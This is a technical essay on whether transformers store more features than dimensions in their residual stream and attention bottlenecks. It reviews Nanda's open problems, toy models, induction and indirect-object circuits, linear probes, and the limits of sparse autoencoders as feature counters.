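# Detecting bottleneck superposition in the residual stream of real transformers

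## What bottleneck superposition is and what Nanda asked

In bottleneck superposition, a neural network stores more features than a space has dimensions, at a point where it only has to carry information and read it back later. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a trained network's weights and internal activations to work out how it functions. Researchers are mostly interested in transformers, the networks behind current language models.

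A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, it has 768 dimensions. Attention heads bring information into it from other positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers compute new information from what is already there. They do this with units called neurons, each of which applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

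A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token is a verb" or "this text is Python code". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat each feature as a direction in activation space. The activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the value of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. A later layer can estimate xᵢ by taking the dot product of the vector with Wᵢ. They offer three working definitions of "feature" and lean towards one without committing to it. The lack of a fixed definition matters a good deal when someone tries to count features.

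A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, and the dot product for one feature then picks up a false signal from others, called interference. The overlap can still be small. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the Welch bound, a classical result that the largest overlap among d unit-length directions in m dimensions is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). For 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 0.036, on a scale where 1 means that two directions coincide. A real model may do much worse than the bound, but geometry alone does not rule out representing many more features than there are dimensions.

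Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would lead a network to use this room. They generated synthetic inputs x with n features, each zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A small network compresses x into m dimensions by h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance assigned to each feature. With 5 dimensions and 20 features that are always present, the network keeps the five most important features and drops the rest. A version without the ReLU does the same however rare the features are. With the ReLU, as features become rarer, the network starts to store extra ones in directions that are not orthogonal, first in opposite pairs and then in other shapes. A negative bias b and the ReLU together reduce small false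 signals to zero. Superposition therefore occurs in trained networks of this kind, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones.

### Carrying features and computing them

Around the turn of 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published a list of open problems about superposition that distinguished two ideas people tended to conflate. Bottleneck superposition, one of the two, is compression in which a linear map takes features from a high-dimensional space into a smaller one and a second linear map recovers them, with no non-linearity in between. The model already has the features and only needs to transmit them in a usable form. Nanda placed this in the residual stream and in the queries, keys and values of attention heads, which are the short vectors (64 dimensions in GPT-2 Small) that determine where a head attends and what information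 it moves.

In neuron superposition, a layer somehow computes more features than it has neurons, so the features outnumber the neurons directly after the non-linear function.

Nanda thought neuron superposition was more important than bottleneck superposition, because anyone who wants to know which features a model has and how it computes them has to deal with it. He also found it far more confusing. Non-linearities make the interference between features much larger, and it was not obvious to him that a network would still benefit from neuron superposition, although networks seemed to use it. One of his early mistakes shows the difference between the two kinds. He built a toy model with a ReLU on the compressed layer and none on the output. Training produced a large positive bias that kept every hidden ReLU switched on, which made the layer linear, and a large negative bias at the output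 to cancel the first one. The non-linearity is useful at the readout, after the bottleneck, but inside the bottleneck it was only a hindrance.

Either kind could exist in a model without the other. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would produce too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, make the related point that even if someone found a perfect set of features for a transformer, the model would still write and read those features through low-dimensional projections, where they would interfere.

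### A definition and a measure

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition in a way that specifies when a feature counts as stored, which "more features than dimensions" leaves open. Shi and colleagues adopt this definition in their survey. A set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, and if a single readout recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. The measure of accuracy is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The readout may be any function. The superposition is called linear if a linear readout is accurate enough, and non-linear otherwise.

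Because superposition requires feature directions to overlap, polysemantic neurons (neurons that respond to several unrelated things) do not prove it. Suppose two neurons carry two features, f₁ and f₂, one each. If we rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees, the first neuron carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so each responds to both features. But there are still only two features in two dimensions, their directions are still at right angles, and rotating back restores the original exactly. The residual stream does not have neurons in this sense. As Elhage and colleagues explain for word embeddings, one can apply an invertible linear map to such a space, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with completely different coordinates.

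In late 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both claims are about the hidden units of MLP layers, which is also how Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay. Neither claim establishes how many features the residual stream carries.

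The definition does not require more features than dimensions. Two slightly overlapping features in a 768-dimensional space satisfy it if a readout recovers both. Shi and colleagues therefore add the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that meet both conditions together, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means there are more features than dimensions. The packing degree depends on the required accuracy, how often the features occur and which readouts are allowed, so it means little unless all three are stated.

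In a toy model, researchers can read the feature directions directly from the matrix W. In a trained transformer, they have to propose the features first and then estimate their directions, and an error at either step changes the count.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores them as h = f₁ − f₂, so the first feature raises h and the second lowers it. The readout is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

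| f₁ | f₂ | h | Readout of f₁ and f₂ | Probability at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.9801 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.0099 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 (wrong) | 0.0001 |

The readout fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². The mean squared error for each feature is then p², its variance is p(1 − p), and R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 at p = 0.01. If the network instead used the whole dimension for f₁ and always read f₂ as absent, its total squared error would be p, or 0.01, compared with 2p², or 0.0002, for the shared code.

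A linear readout does much worse. The squared correlation between f₁ and h is exactly one half for every p, so the best linear readout has R² = 0.5 even when the features are almost never active together. The packing degree of this code is therefore 2 if the readout can use the ReLU, and 0 if it must be linear with R² above 0.5. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a low score from a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations to detect a named property) does not show that the feature is absent.

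The 0.5 follows from a general limit. When features are uncorrelated, the R² scores of their best linear readouts add up to at most the number of dimensions, so two features in one dimension can average no more than 0.5. A linear readout can recover many more features than dimensions only if the features are correlated, so that the presence of some gives information about others. Prieto and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which d features vary together in only m independent ways and a linear readout recovers all d exactly. A count of recovered features above the width would then partly reflect redundancy among the features.

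The same table shows the two kinds of interference that Nanda distinguished. Alternating interference occurs when only one of the two features is present, and the model has to avoid reading the other as present too. Its probability is 2p(1 − p), which is close to 2p for rare features. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present, with probability p². At p = 0.01, alternating interference is about 200 times as common. The ReLU handles it completely, but no readout can resolve simultaneous interference, because h is 0 whether both features are present or neither is. Nanda observed that the toy models mostly learn to handle alternating interference and fail on simultaneous interference, which adds little to their loss as long as the features are rare and independent. Features of real text are often not independent, and two that tend to occur together would interfere simultaneously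 far more often than p² suggests. It therefore matters a good deal which features share a direction, and several of Nanda's questions are about that.

### The eight problems

Nanda found the toy models attractive but complained that almost nobody had checked them against a language model. In problems 4.21 to 4.28 on his list, he asked for such checks in the bottlenecks of real models. He graded the problems by difficulty from A, the easiest, to D.

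- 4.21 (B). An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came after it, and copies that token to the output. To do so it must hold the identity of one of about 50,000 tokens in a value vector of 64 dimensions. How does it store them? Nanda suspected that part of the answer lies at the output, where the softmax (the function that turns the model's scores into probabilities) is very effective at cleaning up interference.
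- 4.22 (B). An induction head depends on an earlier head that records, at each position, which token came just before. How does the residual stream carry this record to the key of the induction head? As a bonus, Nanda asked which subspace the record occupies and whether anything else overlaps with it.
- 4.23 (B). Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Researchers had already traced the attention heads responsible, the indirect object identification circuit. These heads pass names or positions to one another. In what form, and in how many dimensions?
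- 4.24 (B). GPT-2 adds a vector to each token that encodes its place in the text. The toy model predicts that information this important should get dimensions of its own. Does it, and does any other component write to those dimensions? Nanda noted that the position vectors mostly occupy somewhere between 6 and 20 of the 768 dimensions, and advised ignoring the first position, which is often odd.
- 4.25 (C–D). Do the geometric shapes of the toy models, such as pentagons and opposite pairs, turn up in the residual stream? Nanda thought opposite pairs the most likely. He reasoned that the difference between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" matters only where the next word is a day of the week, so it could share a direction with a feature for Python code at almost no cost.
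- 4.26 (C). Do features that often occur together get nearly separate directions, while features that seldom or never meet overlap freely?
- 4.27 (C). Does the model have "genre" directions for newspaper articles, science fiction, code and so on, and does it reuse one subspace for the particular features of each genre? This was Nanda's own speculation. Since a text usually belongs clearly to one type, the genre direction would tell later layers how to interpret the shared subspace.
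- 4.28 (D). Has any model learned to cope with simultaneous interference, so that one dimension serves several features and still works when two of them are present?

The four problems graded B specify the information in advance, so a researcher can look for it without a general method of finding features. For the problems from 4.25 onwards, a researcher needs a set of features before saying anything about their arrangement, and in 2023 there was no established way to get one. It was also unclear how literally to take the shapes. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that superposition would be less uniform in real networks, because features in real networks are correlated and differ in importance and rarity, which distorts the regular shapes.

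Nanda later added a note at the top of the post. He thought work on sparse autoencoders had substantially changed which problems matter, and he told readers to look at that work first. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break activations up into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The community spreadsheet that tracks his lists, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows no finished or current work on any of the eight problems in a copy stored in March 2026. It also grades problem 4.25 as an A, which looks like a mistake because the post grades it C–D. People enter their own projects, so the blanks show only that nobody registered an answer there. Relevant results do exist, mostly in papers on other questions.

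One reading of those results is that bottleneck superposition is already established, because GPT-2 Small distinguishes some 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions and researchers have since recovered large numbers of features from activations. A more cautious reading is that overlap is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the model's own features, as opposed to features supplied by a method or an experimenter, outnumber the dimensions of the space. Prieto and colleagues take a third position, that features do share dimensions, but related features lie close together and reinforce one another instead of spreading apart as they do in the standard toy models.

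## The case from token identities, attention heads and known circuits

The simplest argument for bottleneck superposition, which requires no experiment, is that GPT-2 Small can tell 50,257 tokens apart in 768 dimensions. An induction head seems to do something harder, because it copies a token's identity through a 64-dimensional value vector.

If every token has its own unit-length direction, the Welch bound on the largest overlap rises from 0.036 in the residual stream to √((50,257 − 64)/(64 × 50,256)) ≈ 0.125 in the value vector. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that a set of real vectors in m dimensions can reach the bound only if it has at most m(m + 1)/2 members. That limit is 295,296 vectors in 768 dimensions but only 2,080 in 64, so with 50,257 tokens the largest overlap in a value vector must exceed 0.125.

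If each token counts as a feature, the packing degree defined by Shi and colleagues is about 65 in the residual stream and 785 in the value vector. The readout has to be non-linear. Only one token can be present at a position, so the features "this token is X" are almost uncorrelated, and the R² scores of linear readouts add up to roughly 768 at most, an average of 0.015 per token. But a readout that picks the token with the largest dot product is always correct, because a unit vector's dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with any other unit vector is smaller.

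But token identities could be retrieved just as well in two dimensions. If the 50,257 tokens were points around a circle, the largest dot product would still identify the right one, given enough numerical precision. Retrieval is this easy because a position holds only one token at a time, so the tokens there never produce the simultaneous interference that the toy models fail on.

### Sixteen attributes would be enough

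A network could also label its tokens without superposition. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a network describes an object by combining independent features, such as colour and shape. Olah's example of superposition is a code that gives each of sixteen coloured shapes its own pattern across four binary neurons.

The same construction works for a vocabulary. Sixteen yes/no attributes, each with a direction at right angles to the others, have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, enough to give each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens a different one. The attributes could be meaningful ("begins with a space") or arbitrary. If later layers read the attributes, the model has sixteen features in sixteen dimensions and no superposition. But if later layers have a separate readout for each token, the same vectors hold 50,257 features in superposition.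 So we can't tell from the token vectors alone whether the model uses superposition, because that depends on what the rest of the model does with them.

Olah also explains why the two strategies compete. A space of m bits has about exp(m) distinguishable states. Features that can occur in any combination use up these states exponentially fast, so only m of them fit. Items that never occur together need just one state each, so about exp(m) of them fit, although retrieving them requires a non-linearity. Tokens at a single position never occur together, but most features that researchers care about can. A text can be in French, about law and sarcastic at once, so the ease of storing one token out of 50,257 is weak evidence of how many such features fit. Olah does allow for mixtures of the two strategies, because if only a few features are active at a time, the unused combinations leave room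 for superposition.

The counting argument still holds at the output, where GPT-2 computes a separate dot product for every token in its vocabulary. That puts 50,257 directions in 768 dimensions, so the softmax takes logits computed from overlapping directions. Elsewhere, the argument proves only that the model stores token identity in a compressed form.

### Measurements on output matrices

Liu and colleagues examined these output directions in four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). They treated each token as a feature and each row of the output matrix as its direction, then averaged the squared cosine over all pairs of tokens. This average falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the width of the model, but they did not fit a line because the data were too noisy. They found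 no rows of length zero, so the models represent every token. Since tokens far outnumber dimensions, Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in "strong superposition".

Their toy model also predicts that, under strong superposition, the loss falls as 1/m, where m is the model's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. To test this in real models, they fitted the loss as C/m^α plus a constant for each combination of model family and dataset, and obtained α = 0.91 ± 0.04. This exponent describes how the loss, rather than the overlaps, depends on width.

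The result is good evidence that the token directions spread out over the available space. It is weaker evidence for any particular packing, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. It counts against the most compact attribute code, since sixteen attributes would give a mean squared overlap of about 1/16 at any width. A code whose number of attributes grows with the width would still be consistent with the result. The exponent is hard to attribute to superposition alone, because wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the loss from processing in the layers scales. They also took no measurements in the intermediate layers, which most of Nanda's questions are about.

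Some models do not fit the pattern well. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) computed cosines between the input embeddings of dozens of open models and summarised each model by the mean plus two standard deviations. The values fall into two groups, below 0.1 and above 0.2, and nearly all models in the upper group use a single matrix for both input and output. One of these, Qwen2.5 0.5B, has a value of 0.36, which implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.026, more than twenty times the 1/896 that its width would suggest. Guha takes such embeddings as a sign that the model does not use superposition at this level. That conclusion is too quick, because adding one fixed vector to every row of an output matrix can raise every cosine, but it shifts all the scores equally and so leaves the softmax output unchanged.

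### Copying a token through 64 dimensions

Suppose "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text that has just reached "Marie" again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how two attention heads together predict "Curie". At the first "Curie", a previous-token head in an early layer records that the token before it was "Marie". At the second "Marie", an induction head uses that record to attend to the earlier "Curie" and raises the output score for "Curie".

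Problem 4.21 is about the copying step. Multiplying the embedding matrix, the head's value and output matrices, and the unembedding matrix gives a 50,257 by 50,257 table of how much attending to each token raises the score of each possible output token. For a perfect copier, this table would be the identity matrix. The table's rank is at most 64, so the head can only approximate this, but it still copies successfully if the right token scores highest.

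A rough calculation supports Nanda's guess about the softmax. If the right token scores s and every other token scores 0.125s, the right token gets half of the probability once s reaches about 12.4. Without overlap, s would need to reach about 10.8, so a score about 15% higher is enough to overcome the interference.

GPT-2 Small also doesn't have to send the whole token identity through one head. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) lists three induction heads, in layers 5, 6 and 7. If they read different subspaces, together they have 192 dimensions, and the Welch bound drops from 0.125 to 0.072.

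Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads in two-layer models copy tokens with "some fuzzy matching of semantically similar tokens". Related tokens may therefore lie close together in the value vector. Either shared attributes or overlapping token directions would be expected to produce this closeness. Nobody appears to have published a map of token identities in these vectors, and problem 4.21 remains open.

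### The record of the previous token

Problem 4.22 is a better test because a position has to carry two token identities at once, its own and the previous token's. If both used the same directions, they would interfere with each other.

In Scherlis's two-layer, attention-only models, the previous-token head seems to copy its information to a new subspace, and the induction head's query and key matrices map it back to the usual token embedding. Scherlis checked the heads' roles by replacing their attention scores with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and adding longer matches recovered another 10%. These results confirm where the heads attend, but not how many dimensions the new subspace has or what else uses it.

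*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) looked for a narrow channel in GPT-2 Small from previous-token head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11) to induction head 5.5. It used singular value decomposition, which splits a head's weight matrix into 64 components that each read one direction and write one direction. No component stood out. This makes sense if the signal identifies the previous token, one of 50,257 possibilities, and therefore needs many dimensions, but a signal spread across many dimensions does not necessarily overlap with others.

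The signal may also come from several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. One pair of weight components, a query and a key, produces previous-token attention across several heads in the same layer. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads. The heads seem to read from largely distinct subspaces, perhaps because together they can carry more than a single head could. Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence for distinct subspaces weak, since the similarities were close to those of random matrices. They did not follow the signal into an induction head.

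Nanda's bonus question, whether anything else overlaps with the previous-token subspace, has no answer in this work.

### Names and positions in the indirect object circuit

Problem 4.23, the sentence about Mary and John, has a much clearer answer. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Mover heads copy a name to the output, and inhibition heads pass them this information so that they avoid copying "John".

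Merullo and colleagues scored how strongly each component of one head feeds into a later head. Scores for whole weight matrices were mostly noise, but individual components stood out. One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for feeding into mover head 9.9. Duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds into the inhibition heads through two components. Deleting the strongest component of a single inhibition head generally weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

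They then replaced the output of inhibition head 8.10 with a point on the line that its main component writes to. Moving the point one way made the mover head attend less to the first name, and moving it the other way made it attend less to the second, whatever the names were. So the channel carries a name's position rather than the name itself, and it takes up one dimension per head. When they swapped the whole inhibition channel between matched prompts, the model's preference for the original name fell by 97.5%. However, its prediction switched to the other name in only 35% of cases, so the channel is not the whole mechanism.

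Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, reached a compatible result for the same task. They found that a few singular vectors of the attention matrices are very often enough to express the signals between heads, which let them separate these signals from the rest of the residual stream. Singular vectors of one matrix are at right angles to one another, so signals on different vectors of the same head do not overlap.

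These results are evidence for low-dimensional subspaces. Demonstrating superposition would require showing that other features use the same directions, which neither paper measured.

The closest result to crowding comes from a second task in *Talking Heads*, in which the prompt lists N objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues varied three inhibition components together and recorded which object the mover head attended to. Each list position had its own region of this three-dimensional space. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around 9 or 10 objects. Setting the components to a hand-picked point in the space raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects, so the unmodified model was using the space poorly.

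The nine list positions in three dimensions could be nine features in superposition, but they could equally be nine values of one variable, like the tokens on the circle. The task does require the model to suppress several objects at once, and interference between those signals might explain the failures on long lists. The experiment set only one point at a time, so it could not test for this interference.

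### Position in the text

GPT-2's position vectors are also low-dimensional, as Nanda noted, and in 2023 Adam Yedidia found that they form a helix when plotted along their leading principal components. A helix is useful here because it gives nearby positions similar vectors and distinguishes all of them in a few dimensions. As with tokens, only one position applies at a time, so representing many positions in a few dimensions does not put many features in superposition.

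Problem 4.24 was whether the model reserves these dimensions for position. This can't be determined from the shape of the vectors. It requires projecting the outputs of the attention heads and MLP layers onto the position subspace and comparing the result with projections onto random subspaces of the same dimension. Nobody seems to have done this for GPT-2, so half of the problem is still open.

### What attention layers write

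In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of whole attention layers with MLP outputs and the residual stream. They collected 10 million activation vectors of each type and computed their effective rank, which equals the full width if the activations vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary along a single line. The effective rank was about 60% of the width for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held across layers, datasets and several model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1.

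In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions, or about 1,600 of 4,096, were enough to recover over 99% of the loss that removing that output would cause. The MLP output needed 95.3% of its dimensions and the residual stream 96.9%. A single channel in the indirect object circuit takes up one or two dimensions, far fewer than the attention output needed.

In a standard attention layer, the heads' dimensions add up to the width of the residual stream, so each head could in principle write to its own subspace. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads' subspaces overlap instead, and they found that the output matrix compresses the result further. But overlap between heads doesn't imply overlap between features, because two heads may write the same feature, as the inhibition heads seem to do when they signal which name to avoid. The residual stream's high effective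 rank means that no large block of dimensions is empty, but this doesn't establish superposition, because 4,096 orthogonal features would also fill 4,096 dimensions.

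## Do probes and sparse autoencoders show more features than dimensions?

A set of features that outnumber the dimensions and can occur together would be better evidence than token identities. Researchers have looked for features with probes, which test for properties chosen in advance, and with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn candidate features from the model's activations.

### Probing for named properties

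In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes for more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the language of a text, parts of speech and 21 compound words such as "social security". Each probe could use only a limited number of neurons. Many single neurons detected a compound word almost perfectly in the probing data, but they also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases in a broader sample of text. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of neuron superposition found in a real language model.

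These results are about MLP neurons. The approach doesn't transfer directly to the residual stream, which has no neurons for a probe to select.

The study also doesn't count features, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that conclusively demonstrating superposition requires finding more features than neurons. The smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream, so 100 or so properties fall well short of either number. Gurnee and colleagues still think it's obvious that features outnumber neurons, because GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million). That may be right, but names have the same weakness as evidence that tokens do, because only one full name can end at a given position.

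For the residual stream of that smallest model, a conclusive probing study would need to find at least 513 non-redundant properties. Linear probes could in principle find that many, despite the limit on the R² scores of linear readouts, because a classifier only has to put "present" and "absent" on opposite sides of a threshold. In the code h = f₁ − f₂, thresholds at 0.5 and −0.5 classify both features correctly unless both are present.

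Even 513 successful probes could mislead, because some properties are readable by accident. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a single layer of ReLU neurons with random weights. The inputs are yes/no features, only a few of which are on at once. A probe can test whether inputs A and B are both on by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of the neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If both inputs are on, same-sign weights reinforce each other, so the first group has larger outputs on average. If at most one is on, the two groups cancel on average. The remaining error shrinks as the layer gets wider, and the width needed for a given error grows very slowly with the number of inputs.

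With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 such pairs, and in a sufficiently wide layer a linear readout works for each, although nobody trained the network to compute any of them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why researchers can probe language models for arbitrary combinations of concepts. The theorem is asymptotic and covers only yes/no features, so we can't use it to work out how many accidental features a particular model has. A probe can't distinguish accidental features from those the model carries because later layers use them. Nanda was asking about the features that later layers use, but the definition that Shi and colleagues use requires only overlap and recovery, so accidental features can count as being in superposition too.

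### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE avoids the need for a list of properties. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard version. They first collect activation vectors x from one place in the model and rescale them to a standard average size. An encoder then computes the activation of each latent as

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ and bᵢ are learned. A decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = c + Σ fᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is the direction of latent i and c is a constant vector. Training minimises

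‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖wᵢ‖.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total activation, which pushes most latents to zero on each token. It includes the length of wᵢ because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening wᵢ. Some later versions, called TopK, drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents.

If activations are sums of a few feature directions drawn from a much larger set, an SAE with enough latents may learn directions close to the true ones. But its training objective includes only reconstruction and sparsity, so it doesn't measure whether the model uses a latent.

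### The strongest case

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Their main dictionaries had twice as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions. To score a latent, they had GPT-4 describe it from text that activated it strongly, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict its activations on other text. On average, the latents scored better than random directions, individual coordinates, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one.

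They also tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour. On the indirect object task, they ran the model on a sentence with one name changed and copied selected latent activations into a run on the original sentence. This moved the model's predictions towards those for the changed sentence, with fewer and smaller edits than PCA directions needed. Separately, removing a latent that was active on apostrophes mainly lowered the score for a following "s", as expected from words such as "let's".

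Templeton and colleagues used far larger dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, training three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. For each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Some latents were quite abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE's training data contained only text. The researchers also found that changing latents could steer the model's behaviour in ways that fitted the latents' interpretations.

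Anthropic has not published this model's width, but a million latents is far more than any plausible width. If most of them correspond to features that the model uses, bottleneck superposition is beyond reasonable doubt. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the earlier paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, is weaker evidence because it decomposed the MLP neuron activations of a one-layer transformer, not the residual stream.

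The interventions show that some of these directions affect the output, but not that each direction is a separate feature. In a 512-dimensional space, any 513 directions are linearly dependent, so an edit along at least one of them equals a combination of edits along the others. If the edits are small, its effect on the output is approximately the same combination of their effects. To establish that the directions are separate features, researchers would need to show that the model reads them separately, for thousands of them at once.

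### Who decides how many latents there are?

The researcher chooses how many latents a sparse autoencoder has, so a dictionary with more latents than dimensions does not by itself show that the model has more features than dimensions. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions. Latents in larger dictionaries are also not much easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues found similar interpretability scores for dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions.

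The researcher sets only an upper limit on how many latents an SAE uses. In the three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left roughly 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million live ones. The live count kept rising with the limit and showed no sign of levelling off at a number set by the model. Templeton and colleagues also expect better training to reduce the number of dead latents, which would change the live count.

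A second reply is that larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations more accurately. This is true, but the objective can reward extra latents even when there is no superposition at all. Suppose a two-dimensional space holds two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂, at right angles. The correct dictionary has two latents. When both features are present, both latents are active and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. Now consider an SAE with three latents:

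- ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with direction (1, 0)
- ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with direction (0, 1)
- √2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with direction (1, 1)/√2

This SAE also reconstructs every case exactly. When both features are present, only the third latent is active and the penalty is √2λ, or about 1.41λ. The wrong dictionary therefore has a lower training loss than the correct one, and it has more latents than the space has dimensions.

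Something like this may happen in real models. Cunningham and colleagues found several apostrophe latents in one dictionary, each active in different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't". These could be separate features of the model, or combinations of an apostrophe feature with features for the surrounding words. SAE training would favor learning these latents in either case. Shi and colleagues list such splitting, in which several latents represent one feature, among the documented failures of SAEs.

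### Random directions and untrained models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE scores when it can learn very little. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This SAE scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on how well descriptions predicted its latents' activations (0.87 against 0.90), how well single latents detected named concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits to the model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72). It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE.

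That comparison is limited as evidence against SAEs because the directions still had plenty of room to learn. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 58% and the editing score to about 0.6, although detection of named concepts still matched the trained SAE at one sparsity setting. Training the directions clearly helps, but good scores on the usual tests are not enough to establish that the latents are the model's features.

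Their experiment on synthetic data casts more doubt on using SAEs to count features. They generated 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one recovered only 3), while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When feature frequencies varied widely, as they probably do in text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. An SAE could therefore explain "at least 65%" of the variance, as reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, even if most of its latents did not match real features.

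A related control changes the model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the latents scored about as well for interpretability as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, which left the SAEs nothing consistent to find.

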